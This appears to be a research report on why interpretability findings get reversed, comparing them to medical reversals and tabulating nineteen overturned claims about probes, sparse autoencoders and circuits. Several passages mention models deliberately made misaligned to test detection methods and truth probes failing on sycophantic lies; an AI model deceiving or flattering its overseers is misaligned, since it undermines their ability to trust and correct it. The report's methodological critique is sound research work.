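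A claim about a circuit is harder to establish than a claim that a drug works. A trial can show that a drug saves lives even if nobody knows how, and doctors can prescribe it anyway. A circuit claim is about how a model does something, and even trials, medicine's best test, don't provide that kind of explanation. A large effect from patching is comparable to a successful trial, so the mechanism still needs separate evidence.

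Reconstruction error and auto-interpretability scores are surrogate endpoints. Researchers who improved these scores had measured $a$ in the equation for CAST and assumed $b$. Korznikov and colleagues used partly random dictionaries to show that some of these scores can be high without the learned features they were supposed to indicate. The hormone therapy example suggests that even if a score did predict usefulness for one type of SAE, researchers would have to check it again for the next type, since a new training method could improve the score by a different route.

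Like a placebo, a network with random weights shows how much of a result would appear without the supposed cause. Interpretability can also use *blinding*, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. Ioannidis notes that early trials of stents, tubes that hold an artery open, may have exaggerated the benefit because doctors knew which patients had them. Bolukbasi and colleagues blinded the annotators in their BERT study, and studies of whether a neuron's triggers are related need the same precaution.

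*Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) treats contradicted practices differently from those that lack good evidence. Interpretability needs this distinction too, because the claim that consistency identifies a model's knowledge has been contradicted, while the claim that SAEs find real features has only lost some of its support.

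### What doesn't carry over

Medicine's reversals are slow because trials involve patients. Haslam and colleagues found that doctors had used the reversed cancer treatments for a median of nine years, and one for 50. Researchers may have to wait years for enough deaths to compare treatments, and if a treatment seems to work very well, withholding it from a comparison group may be unethical. Interpretability researchers face neither problem, and many of their decisive tests took days or weeks on networks that anyone could download, so a long delay is harder to excuse.

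Researchers have less reason to retest old findings in interpretability than in medicine, because language models change every few months while human bodies change very little in 50 years. A trial of an old drug is still useful to the next patient, but a careful retest of a claim about GPT-2 may tell us little about current models.

More money also depends on findings in medicine than in interpretability. A reversal can end a large business for a drug company. In 2008 American regulators approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer through a fast-track programme. The drug cost about $88,000 a year per patient. They withdrew the approval in 2011, after further evidence that it did not help patients live longer. Interpretability companies exist, but few customers depend on any particular claim about neurons or circuits. Researchers' attachment to their own methods is probably a bigger source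 of bias in interpretability than money is.

Fraud is the main recorded cause of retraction, but it doesn't help explain the reversals in interpretability. None of the critics discussed so far alleges it. In most cases the original measurements were correct, and later researchers could reproduce them before showing that they meant something else. That doesn't prove fraud is absent, because few people have looked for it and the field rarely retracts anything. Many of its papers are preprints, which researchers post online themselves, and a warning may never reach the copy people read. *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences* examined preprints of 30 papers that journals had later retracted and found that only 11 carried a clear notice.

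Nath and colleagues distinguish errors of planning from errors of execution, a distinction that fits interpretability better than the one between fraud and honesty. Peer reviewers can spot a wrong study design from the paper, but not a mislabelled bottle. Most of the reversals described so far came from errors of planning, such as a missing control or a measure that didn't match the claim. Errors of execution presumably happen too, but finding them would take someone with access to the code and data, because a published description of the method wouldn't reveal them.

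### Trials of methods already in use

Medical researchers put a good deal of effort into checking existing practices. More than half of the trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues examined tested an established practice. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for such trials, and 63.9% of the reversals came from studies with no industry funding and 9.1% from studies funded only by industry.

Interpretability has few equivalents. The closest are the practical comparisons of 2025 and benchmarks such as *MIB*. The groups that ran the main tests of SAEs had themselves invested in SAEs. They deserve credit for publishing unfavourable results, but a field can't count on researchers to publish evidence against methods they have invested in.

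An interpretability study closer to a clinical trial would name in advance its main outcome and the best simple method to compare against. Ioannidis argued for public registration of trials, partly so that doctors would know when further evidence was on the way. Registration also makes it harder to switch the main outcome once the results are in. This would matter for circuits because Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers measure it. If researchers had to choose the measure beforehand, they couldn't pick the one that gave the best score, though they could still pick a bad one.

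Outcome measures are the hardest part of medicine's approach for interpretability to copy. A medical trial can count deaths, but interpretability researchers who want to prevent harm from AI have no similar event to count. The tasks that DeepMind's team now prefers are also surrogate endpoints, because they stand in for safety problems, but they are much closer to the real outcome than reconstruction error is. Validating them would require cases in which people later learned whether a model had been deceptive or dangerous. For now, many of the clearest cases are models that researchers deliberately made misaligned, and a method that works on those may not work on a model that became misaligned without anyone intending it.

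## A taxonomy of the failures

A poor choice of outcome measure explains many, but not all, reversals of interpretability findings. Some findings changed with the random seed, and sometimes two incompatible explanations passed the same tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such problems into four failure modes, which cover most of the known cases.

### Four failure modes

*Dead Salmons* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network. A good one correctly answers questions about the network, such as what it would output with a certain neuron held at zero. The average error of an explanation $e$ is

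$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\big(N(q),\, S_e(q)\big)\right],$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from some chosen set, $N(q)$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that $e$ predicts, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. Each failure mode is a different problem with this quantity.

- *Estimation error.* Researchers test only a sample of inputs, so the explanation that looks best may not have the lowest $L$. The circuits that changed when Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts are an example.
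- *Misspecification.* Every explanation of the permitted kind has a high $L$. Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT failed in this way, because the network stored "mine" and "yours" instead.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations share the lowest $L$. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was supposed to find what a model knows, but any yes-or-no property of a question satisfies its objective perfectly.
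- *Claim mismatch.* The explanation does well on the questions tested, but the claim is about different ones. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts later tokens, while most readers took "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from examples.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A larger sample reduces estimation error but does not reduce the other three. Misspecification calls for a wider class of explanations, and claim mismatch calls for a different measurement or a weaker claim.

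For non-identifiability, *Dead Salmons* recommends either restricting the permitted explanations or asking harder questions. It gives an example where only the second works. A tiny network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. With B held at zero, the network still gives the right answer, so A alone looks like a perfect circuit, and B alone does too for the same reason. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right, because A and B are interchangeable. But if A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will separate the candidates.

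### One dataset and no baseline

Two other problems are common enough to deserve their own classes. One is *dependence on one dataset*, as with the BERT neuron that seemed to respond to questions about songs until Bolukbasi and colleagues tried other text. *Dead Salmons* lists variation between datasets under estimation error. That classification fits when the second dataset is another sample of the same kind of text, but no number of extra Quora questions would have revealed the neuron's response to dates in Wikipedia. This class is therefore better treated as a form of claim mismatch, in which researchers test one kind of input and make a claim about all kinds. It may be much more common than the known reversals suggest. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

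The other is a *missing simple baseline*. If the missing comparison is with a random network, the failure is a claim mismatch, because the probe's accuracy doesn't show what training added. But failing to compare an SAE with an ordinary probe is a new class of failure, because all four failure modes concern whether an explanation is right. An explanation can be right, unique and precisely estimated but still less useful than a simple classifier.

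Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, proposed an earlier typology of failures in methods that explain a system's decisions to its users. Their "unstable" explanations, which differ between similar cases, partly correspond to estimation error. Their "incompatible" explanations, which come from different methods applied to the same decision, resemble non-identifiability. The typology also covers mistakes by the person reading the explanation, which the four modes leave out. The case of the BERT annotator who recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences would belong in that category.

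### Nineteen reversals

The table applies these classes to the main reversals. The classes and grades are this report's own judgements, and another reader could reasonably disagree about several rows. A case counts as claim mismatch if researchers could have measured the claimed quantity more directly, and as non-identifiability if rival explanations would have passed the original test. "Yes" in the last column means that the networks, data and methods needed for the later test or a close equivalent already existed when the claim appeared.

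| Claim | Correction | Exposing test | Failure class | Grade | Possible at publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop shows what an image classifier relied on (before 2018) | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Random weights | Claim mismatch | Disputed | Yes |
| One neuron holds nearly all of a network's information about sentiment (2017) | Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019 | Refit without the neuron | Claim mismatch | Narrowed | Yes |
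| Many neurons have no single meaning (2020) | Cammarata and others, 2026 | Retrained networks, new tools | Claim mismatch | Disputed | Partly |
| Othello-GPT's representation of the board isn't linear (2022) | Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | New labels | Misspecification | Overturned | Yes |
| Consistency picks out a model's knowledge (2022) | Farquhar and colleagues, 2023 | Proof, planted words | Non-identifiability | Overturned | Yes |
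| Successful editing confirms where a fact is stored (2022) | Hase and colleagues, 2023 | Edits at other layers | Claim mismatch | Overturned | Yes |
| The indirect-object circuit is 87% faithful (2022) | Miller and colleagues, 2024 | Other ablations | Claim mismatch | Narrowed | Yes |
| Induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning (2022) | Yin and Steinhardt, 2025 | Tasks with examples | Claim mismatch | Narrowed | Partly |
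| A network combines permutations by multiplying matrices (2023) | Stander and colleagues, 2023; Wu and colleagues, 2024 | Rival explanation, then proofs | Non-identifiability | Narrowed | Partly |
| A truth direction carries over between datasets (2023) | Ying and colleagues, 2026 | New kinds of lie | One dataset | Narrowed | Yes |
| A direction that works under patching is where a network stores a variable (2023) | Makelov and colleagues, 2023 | Random weights | More than one | Disputed | Yes |
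| Automated search finds the circuit for a task (2023) | Méloux and colleagues, 2026 | New samples and settings | Estimation error | Narrowed | Yes |
| A high auto-interpretability score shows that a latent is a real feature (2023) | Heap and colleagues, 2025; Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 | Random networks and dictionaries | Claim mismatch | Overturned | Yes |
| SAEs with different seeds find the same features (2023) | Paulo and Belrose, 2025 | New seed | More than one | Narrowed | Yes |
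| A large enough SAE finds a model's basic features (2023) | Leask and colleagues, 2025 | Other dictionary sizes | Claim mismatch | Overturned | Yes |
| Language models learn a map of the world (2024) | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025 | Random layers | Claim mismatch | Narrowed | Yes |
| SAE latents classify text better than simple methods (before 2025) | Smith and colleagues, 2025; Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary probes | No simple baseline | Overturned | Yes |
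| SAE latents are a good way to steer models (before 2025) | *AxBench*, 2025 | Prompting | No simple baseline | Disputed | Yes |
| Neuron circuits must be much larger than SAE circuits (before 2026) | Arora and colleagues, 2026 | Different units and ranking | Claim mismatch | Overturned | Partly |

Several of these claims, especially the ones about SAEs, were expectations or working assumptions more than published findings. Ten of the 19 are claim mismatches, or 11 counting the case that depends on one dataset.

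This differs somewhat from what *Dead Salmons* would predict, since that paper argues that non-identifiability is the common root of the field's problems. Part of the difference is definitional. High probe accuracy is compatible both with a network that uses the information and with one that ignores it, so every claim mismatch could also count as non-identifiability. But that reading often makes the problem sound harder than it is. To find out whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit, Hase and colleagues didn't need a theory of which explanations are unique, because they could edit other layers and compare the results.

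Some of these classes have counterparts in medicine. Misleading surrogate endpoints are claim mismatches, small trials suffer from estimation error, and a treatment that works only in some settings resembles a finding that depends on one dataset. Non-identifiability has no close counterpart, because trials don't have to establish a mechanism. The table omits simple coding errors and misconduct, which is the largest category in recent studies of retractions.

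### Two cases that fit more than one class

When SAEs with different seeds learn different latents, the failure is probably part estimation error and part non-identifiability, in proportions that depend on how long the SAE has trained. More training data should fix estimation error, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments it helped only up to a point. The latents that stayed unstable seemed to share a region of activation space across runs, which looks more like non-identifiability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same result to recommend treating the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a latent or a whole subspace, as a hypothesis to test, since an explanation can be stable at one level and unstable at another.

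Researchers explain the other case, the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP of GPT-2, in ways that put it in different classes. On Makelov and colleagues' account it is a claim mismatch, because the patch measured what the network does in an artificial state and not what it normally does. *Dead Salmons* attributes it to *overdetermination*, a form of non-identifiability in which several pathways can each produce the behaviour. Wu and colleagues, who helped develop the search method, regard the supposed illusions as artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, which would make them closer to estimation error. The random-weights result counts against this as a full explanation, because if a search succeeds in an MLP that has learned nothing, a better sample of prompts is unlikely to make success informative.

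### Audits of the literature

The table contains only claims that somebody retested. Several groups have instead audited sets of papers or research projects to see how common certain weaknesses are.

Lin and Liu found no section on causal assumptions in 30 papers, but another of their results bears more directly on claim mismatch. Working from the same titles and abstracts, their coders counted papers that used a score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without explaining why the score supports it. They counted 19 of 30 under a strict rule and 26 under a lenient one. The strict count included all six papers on SAEs and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching had made its users more careful.

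However, the groups are small, and the coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. They also get some details wrong, such as placing Bricken and colleagues' features in GPT-2, when the model was a one-layer transformer.

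Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could imply a higher rung of Pearl's causal ladder than the method reaches. The rate was highest in papers on circuits, averaging 64%, and lowest in applied work, at 35%. In a typical example, a patching experiment leads to a claim about "the circuit", which implies that there is only one.

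Language models did the labelling, and seven models given the same instructions produced rates from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5, which had produced the main figure with some human oversight, gave 42% when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt. The coding rules also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". The rules treat "encodes" as the strongest kind of claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the rate as a measure of unreliable findings. One of the papers they used to calibrate the labels had inflated wording, but several groups had replicated its results.

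*The Story is Not the Science* describes an AI evaluator that ran the code of 30 interpretability projects. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, which covers whether the plan, results and conclusions are consistent with each other.

These rates are alarming, but they reveal little about published research. AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and only ten came from human researchers. A project also failed a check if it failed in any one of three runs, and there were at least ten checks of reproducibility. If a project had an independent 80% chance of passing each of ten checks, it would fail at least one with probability

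$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

The headline figure is about what one would expect from the number of checks. The human-written projects passed 78.9% of all checks on average. On the check that penalised repeated code, the evaluator agreed with the human expert only 30–40% of the time. Each project had only one human expert for comparison.

All 20 AI-written projects and four of the ten human-written ones lacked adequate error bars or significance tests. One published project on removing concepts from language models reported how well its method resisted attacks, but the code for those tests was missing. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts identified and another 51 that they had missed.

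The table leaves out broken and missing code. This surely affects some published results, but the usual exposing tests don't check for it. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which audits how five papers report their SAE evaluations, discloses two bugs in its own software that had changed published numbers. In one of them, adding an unrelated calculation silently shifted the confidence intervals. The paper also notes that any audit based on reading can establish what a paper reports but not what its authors did, so it will miss a control that they ran and never wrote up.

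### The same failure in new methods

Claim mismatch recurs as methods change. Tests on untrained networks exposed it in saliency maps and probes around 2018, in patched directions in 2023 and in auto-interpretability scores in 2025. These methods have little in common, but each time researchers had a number or picture that looked right and hadn't checked whether an untrained network would also produce it. Lin and Liu's figures on patching are limited evidence, but they suggest that a warning about a method helps that method's users more than it helps anyone else.

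Hu and colleagues find the same pattern in neuroscience. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but a bird with permanent damage there recovers. The immediate effect is therefore poor evidence of what the region itself does, since silencing it also disturbs the regions that depend on it. Neuroscientists had also learned that a cell's response to faces doesn't show what role it plays in recognising them. Researchers studying image classifiers later repeated much of this history with artificial neurons. One likely reason is that each new method gives researchers a new quantity they can easily measure before they know how it relates to the mechanism.

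Estimation error also recurs, though the table has only one clear case. The newest example is *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which reports that choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variance of auto-interpretability scores.

The pattern also depends on what critics look for. A test with random weights is easy to run and well known, so someone is likely to apply it to every new method. Rival explanations of a large model are much harder to find, which may be the main reason non-identifiability is rare in the table.

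The table also can't show which methods are least reliable. Suppose researchers had published 200 claims based on probes and 20 based on circuits, and critics had reversed four of each. Each method would have four rows in the table, but the failure rates would be 2% and 20%. Estimating the real rates would require a study that starts from the original claims, as Ioannidis's did. *Mechanist* comes close, since it gave its AI systems only the claims of 16 papers and had them design their own experiments. But its grades measure the quality of those experiments, including whether training and test data stayed separate, rather than how many claims held up.

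### Proposals for auditable research

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed replications and criticisms at any time, including results too small for a paper. Their main example is the dispute over matrices and cosets. The platform would track which claims depend on which others, so if a later test undermined causal tracing, for example, readers could see every finding that relied on it. Recording successful retests as well would make it possible to calculate failure rates. The discussions would lead to guidelines, and Lan and colleagues cite GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, as a precedent.

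Other proposals concern what a paper should contain. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, number the assumptions behind it, test at least one and explain what would follow if it failed. *Dead Salmons* recommends uncertainty estimates, comparisons with null models and, where several explanations fit, a report of all of them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) requires claims meant to help engineers fix a model to have a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many current interpretations do not meet this standard.

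Disclosure alone would not have prevented some of the reversals. Burns and colleagues stated their assumption that few features besides truth would be consistent in the way CCS requires, but it was false, and only a test or a proof could show that. Lin and Liu's requirement to test assumptions is therefore more valuable than the requirement to list them, though it takes more work. They acknowledge that authors might fill the new sections with boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

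## Which failures could have been predicted

Researchers already had what they needed to run 15 of the 19 tests that exposed the failures, or close equivalents, when the claims appeared, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted the results. Suppose a paper reports that a new score rates a network's features highly. A sceptic might predict that scores of this kind often mislead, that this particular paper will fail, or that it will fail because a random network scores just as well. Each prediction needs different evidence. The failure rate of similar scores would support the first prediction without identifying which papers will fail. A flaw in the paper's method would suggest how it could fail, but the finding might still hold.

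### The chance that a positive finding is true

The best-known argument about whole classes of findings comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which appeared in the same year as the study of highly cited treatments. Suppose the researchers in a field test $R$ true hypotheses for every false one. A study detects a true effect with probability $1-\beta$, called its power, and wrongly reports a false one with probability $\alpha$, usually 0.05. For each false hypothesis tested, the field then produces an average of $(1-\beta)R$ correct positive findings and $\alpha$ mistaken ones. The share of positive findings that are true, or positive predictive value, is

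$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{R - \beta R + \alpha}.$$

With 80% power, a 5% significance threshold and even odds that a tested hypothesis is true ($R = 1$), the probability that a significant finding is true is 0.8/0.85, or 94%. If only one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false ($R = 0.1$), the probability falls to 0.08/0.13, or 62%, even though the experiments have the same power and threshold.

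Ioannidis then added bias. Let $u$ be the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive, for example because they tried several analyses and kept the best. With $u = 0.3$, a false hypothesis yields a positive finding with probability 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.335, and a true one with probability 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.86. The share of positive findings that are true falls from 94% to 72% in one case and from 62% to 20% in the other.

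Findings are less reliable where researchers test many unlikely hypotheses and can analyse the data in many ways. Ioannidis gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field where the methods were still experimental and researchers reported only their best results. Interpretability fits this description well, since a researcher may choose one latent from tens of thousands.

However, nobody knows the formula's inputs for interpretability research. Researchers don't record how many neurons or circuits they looked at before reporting one, so $R$ is unknown. Most papers report a score without a significance test, so $\alpha$ and the power are undefined. The formula also treats each hypothesis as either true or false, an assumption that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses. Eight of the 19 reversals don't fit this assumption because they only narrowed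 a claim.

Its use in medicine is disputed too. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are common but objected that the proof has "a degree of circularity", because the model itself prevents any study from providing strong evidence. In an *Author's Reply*, Ioannidis (2007) answered that the estimated chance of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% depending on the type of study, and that most estimates would probably stay below 50% even without bias.

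The formula is still useful for understanding null models. If a claim is about what a network learned in training, $\alpha$ is the rate at which the method succeeds on networks that have learned nothing, and researchers can measure that. Suppose the method succeeds equally often on trained and random networks. Then the power equals $\alpha$, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\alpha R}{\alpha R + \alpha} = \frac{R}{R+1},$$

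which is the probability that the claim was true before anyone ran the experiment. The result adds no evidence at all. Makelov and colleagues' search, which found a working direction in an MLP with random weights, comes close to this case.

### Betting on replications

Psychologists and economists have tested whether people can predict which findings will fail to replicate. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, set up markets on 44 psychology studies that other teams were about to replicate. Each participant got $100 to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated, so a price of 70 cents implied a probability of about 70%. Of the 41 replications completed, 16 succeeded. The markets predicted 29 of the 41 outcomes correctly (71%), while the average answer in a survey taken before trading was right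 for 23 of 40 (58%).

Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right in 25 of the 41 cases (61%), so the markets' advantage was modest. Their advantage was larger in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues, 2018), which covered 21 experiments. Thirteen replications succeeded, and the markets predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly (86%), compared with 62% for always predicting success.

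*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these two projects with two others. Across 103 findings, the markets were right 73% of the time, while always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. The traders were too optimistic, as their prices implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did.

Dreber and colleagues also used the prices to estimate how likely each hypothesis was before anyone tested it. The median was 8.8%, or odds of about one to ten, like the less favourable example above. The original finding raised the median to 56%. A successful replication raised it to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to about 6%. A field that ran such markets could estimate the inputs that interpretability lacks.

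The latest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. SCORE's replication project found that just over half of 274 claims held up. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026), two groups forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers, one using surveys and markets and the other using structured discussion. Both reached an AUROC of 0.76, with accuracies of 73% and 68%. Only 37 replications were available to check the forecasts, so an accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The programme's announcement, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026), gives 76% and 78%, which come from each method's best-performing metric.

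Machines did worse. None of the three AI systems described in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) could separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. These SCORE systems relied on methods such as knowledge graphs and simulated markets, so their failure may not tell us much about current language models. Earlier results had looked better. The statistical model in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) was 70% accurate. A market of trading bots at Penn State was about 90% accurate, but it scored only 68 of 192 papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (2023) found that another model had duplicate papers in its training data and that its predictions tracked writing style, so it may have learned a shortcut, as probes do.

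These forecasts also concern only whether the same experiment will give the same result again, and most of the reversed interpretability findings would have passed that test. Traders in an interpretability market would have to bet on the result of a specific new test, such as whether a random network will score within five points of the trained one. Settling such a bet would take little work, and Dreber and colleagues suggest reducing the work further by opening markets on many studies and replicating a random few. Nobody seems to have run such a market for interpretability, so we don't know how accurately its researchers would predict the results. Market prices also wouldn't show why traders expected a claim to fail.

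### A checklist built from past mistakes

A checklist is better suited to predicting how a finding will fail. In sciences that use machine learning to make predictions, for example, findings can fail through *data leakage*, where a model scores well in testing because of clues that won't exist in the situation the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields.

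They divide leakage into eight types, which fall into three groups:

- *Training and test data mix.* For example, the same record appears in both.
- *The model uses information it shouldn't have.* One model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- *The test data don't match the claim.* A study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

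Kapoor and Narayanan then examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars. They found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older method. When they corrected it, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUROC in the fourth.

Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist has 21 questions that ask researchers to argue why their results are free of each type of leakage. They report that it would have exposed the errors in all four papers, none of which a reader could have found from the text alone. But they already knew the errors when they tried the checklist, so that knowledge could have leaked into their test. A fairer test would give the checklist to people who don't know which papers are flawed. They also acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that researchers may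 answer wrongly in good faith.

Much of this applies directly to probes. The chatbot conversations whose wording revealed the user's age or gender resemble the blood pressure case, and the BERT neuron that seemed to be about songs is a case of test data that don't match the claim. But the checklist doesn't cover whether a network uses the information a probe finds, or whether a rival explanation fits equally well. An interpretability checklist would need to add questions drawn from the field's own failures, and even then it would cover only known kinds of failure. A list written in 2020 would probably not have mentioned dormant pathways, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2023.

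### Sorting the reversals

The 19 reversals can be sorted by how much a careful researcher could have known at publication. In eight cases, a cheap and already familiar test would have caught the problem:

| Claim | Test | Earlier use of the test |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron holds nearly all the information about sentiment (2017) | Refit without the neuron | Routine in regression |
| SAEs with different seeds find the same features (2023) | Second seed | Retraining of the sentiment network, 2019 |
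| Automated search finds the circuit for a task (2023) | Resampled prompts | Standard in statistics for decades |
| A direction that works under patching is where a variable is stored (2023) | Random weights | Saliency maps and probes, around 2018 |
| A high auto-interpretability score shows a real feature (2023) | Random weights | Saliency maps and probes, around 2018 |
| Language models learn a map of the world (2024) | Random layers | Saliency maps and probes, around 2018 |
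| SAE latents classify text better than simple methods (before 2025) | Ordinary probe | Common in probing research by 2019 |
| SAE latents are a good way to steer models (before 2025) | Prompting | Everyday use |

In another eight cases, researchers could have foreseen the kind of problem but not the specific instance. Li and colleagues could have known that a probe's failure depends on its labels, but they would still have had to think of the labels "mine" and "yours". By 2023 it was clear that a finding might not carry over to other data, but not that truth probes would fail on sycophantic lies. Researchers could have foreseen that any explanation of the permutation network might have a rival, but someone still had to think of the one based on cosets. The claims about large SAEs and the 87% faithful circuit also belong in this group. So does Guided Backprop, because comparisons with random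 weights were not yet an established check on saliency maps.

Two cases in this group are borderline. The proof against contrast-consistent search takes one line of algebra, but finding it required asking what else would satisfy the objective. Editing a fact at a different layer now looks like an obvious control for the claim that editing confirms where the fact is stored. That control would have been easy to run, but it had no clear precedent.

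The last three cases depended on later tools or networks. The argument that many neurons do have a single meaning is based partly on retrained networks. Yin and Steinhardt could separate induction heads from function vector heads only after other researchers had discovered the latter. Arora and colleagues needed a better way to rank neurons before they could find circuits as small as those made from SAE latents.

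The table includes both failures caused by a missing simple baseline, but neither of the two clear cases of non-identifiability. This makes sense because comparing a result with an ordinary probe doesn't require a new idea, but coming up with a rival explanation does.

### Checking for hindsight bias

People tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, and these cases were sorted with every outcome known. The table's last column partly guards against this by requiring a test that existed before the claim. Without that requirement, the table would probably have included the two borderline cases.

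Lin and Liu make this mistake when they write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern that patching might activate parallel pathways. They cite Makelov and colleagues for this concern, but that paper was published a year after Wang and colleagues' paper, which had itself reported the backup heads.

Researchers can also know which test to run without being able to predict its result. Given the hopes for SAE probes, SAE researchers betting in a prediction market in 2024 might well have picked the wrong outcome. The table therefore supports the claim that running these tests would have exposed the problems, but not that experts would have predicted the results.

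A more serious weakness is that the table contains only failures, so it can't show how often the same tests would have raised false alarms. Suppose a test flags 80% of wrong claims and 20% of sound ones. If 30 of 100 claims are wrong, it flags 24 wrong claims and 14 sound ones, so 63% of its warnings are correct. If only 10 are wrong, it flags 8 wrong claims and 18 sound ones, so only 31% of its warnings are correct. This is the PPV formula again, with failed claims in place of true hypotheses. The dispute over Guided Backprop shows that false alarms are a real possibility.

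A fair test would give forecasters a mixture of claims that failed and claims that held up, described as they were at publication. GPT-5 could often predict from a latent's description whether the latent would reappear under other seeds, which is weak evidence that such forecasts might work. But people and language models may remember the corrections to well-known papers, as Claude remembered the indirect-object circuit. A better test would record forecasts now about recent claims that nobody has retested, such as the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

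### What the safeguards cost

Null models are often the safeguard that takes the least compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several of them, such as shuffled labels or a random rotation of the activations, require at most one extra run of the network, and the Monte Carlo test needs only about 20 random copies. They take much more compute when the method itself involves training, since 20 random SAEs would take about ten days on one processor.

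*Repeat seeds* work like replications. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that, with prior odds of one to ten, 80% power and no bias, one positive result makes a hypothesis 62% likely to be true, and a second independent one makes it 96% likely. But new seeds vary only the randomness in training. If all the harmless prompts contain question marks, ten probes trained with different seeds can all learn to detect question marks. Retraining the language model itself with new seeds is far too expensive for most researchers, although some developers release several versions of small models that differ only in their seeds.

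Setting thresholds in advance takes almost no effort, but they are harder to use well than they look. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to keep track of nested brackets. Before the analysis, McCann set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of the network. One required the network's outputs to differ from those of an exact algorithm by less than 0.0001 on a standard measure. The difference was 0.000174, and McCann reported a near miss instead of relaxing the threshold.

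The explanation passed the other three tests, but McCann says these passes were trivial. One test compared the explanation's weights with the network's, and McCann had built the explanation from those same weights. The other two required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of interventions. The originally planned prediction method gave correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 across five seeds. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions are mathematically guaranteed to equal the measurements, apart from rounding. When McCann used the explanation to predict effects in networks trained with other seeds, where the test could fail, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. A researcher can therefore make a fixed threshold meaningless by changing what it is applied to.

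*Registered reports*, in which a journal reviews a study's design before the results exist, would help with this. *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (Center for Open Science, 2018) counted 125 journals that had adopted the format in four years. In interpretability, the review could easily take longer than the experiment. None of the eight failures in the table clearly came from a moved threshold, so registered reports would probably have prevented fewer of them than null models or simple baselines would have.

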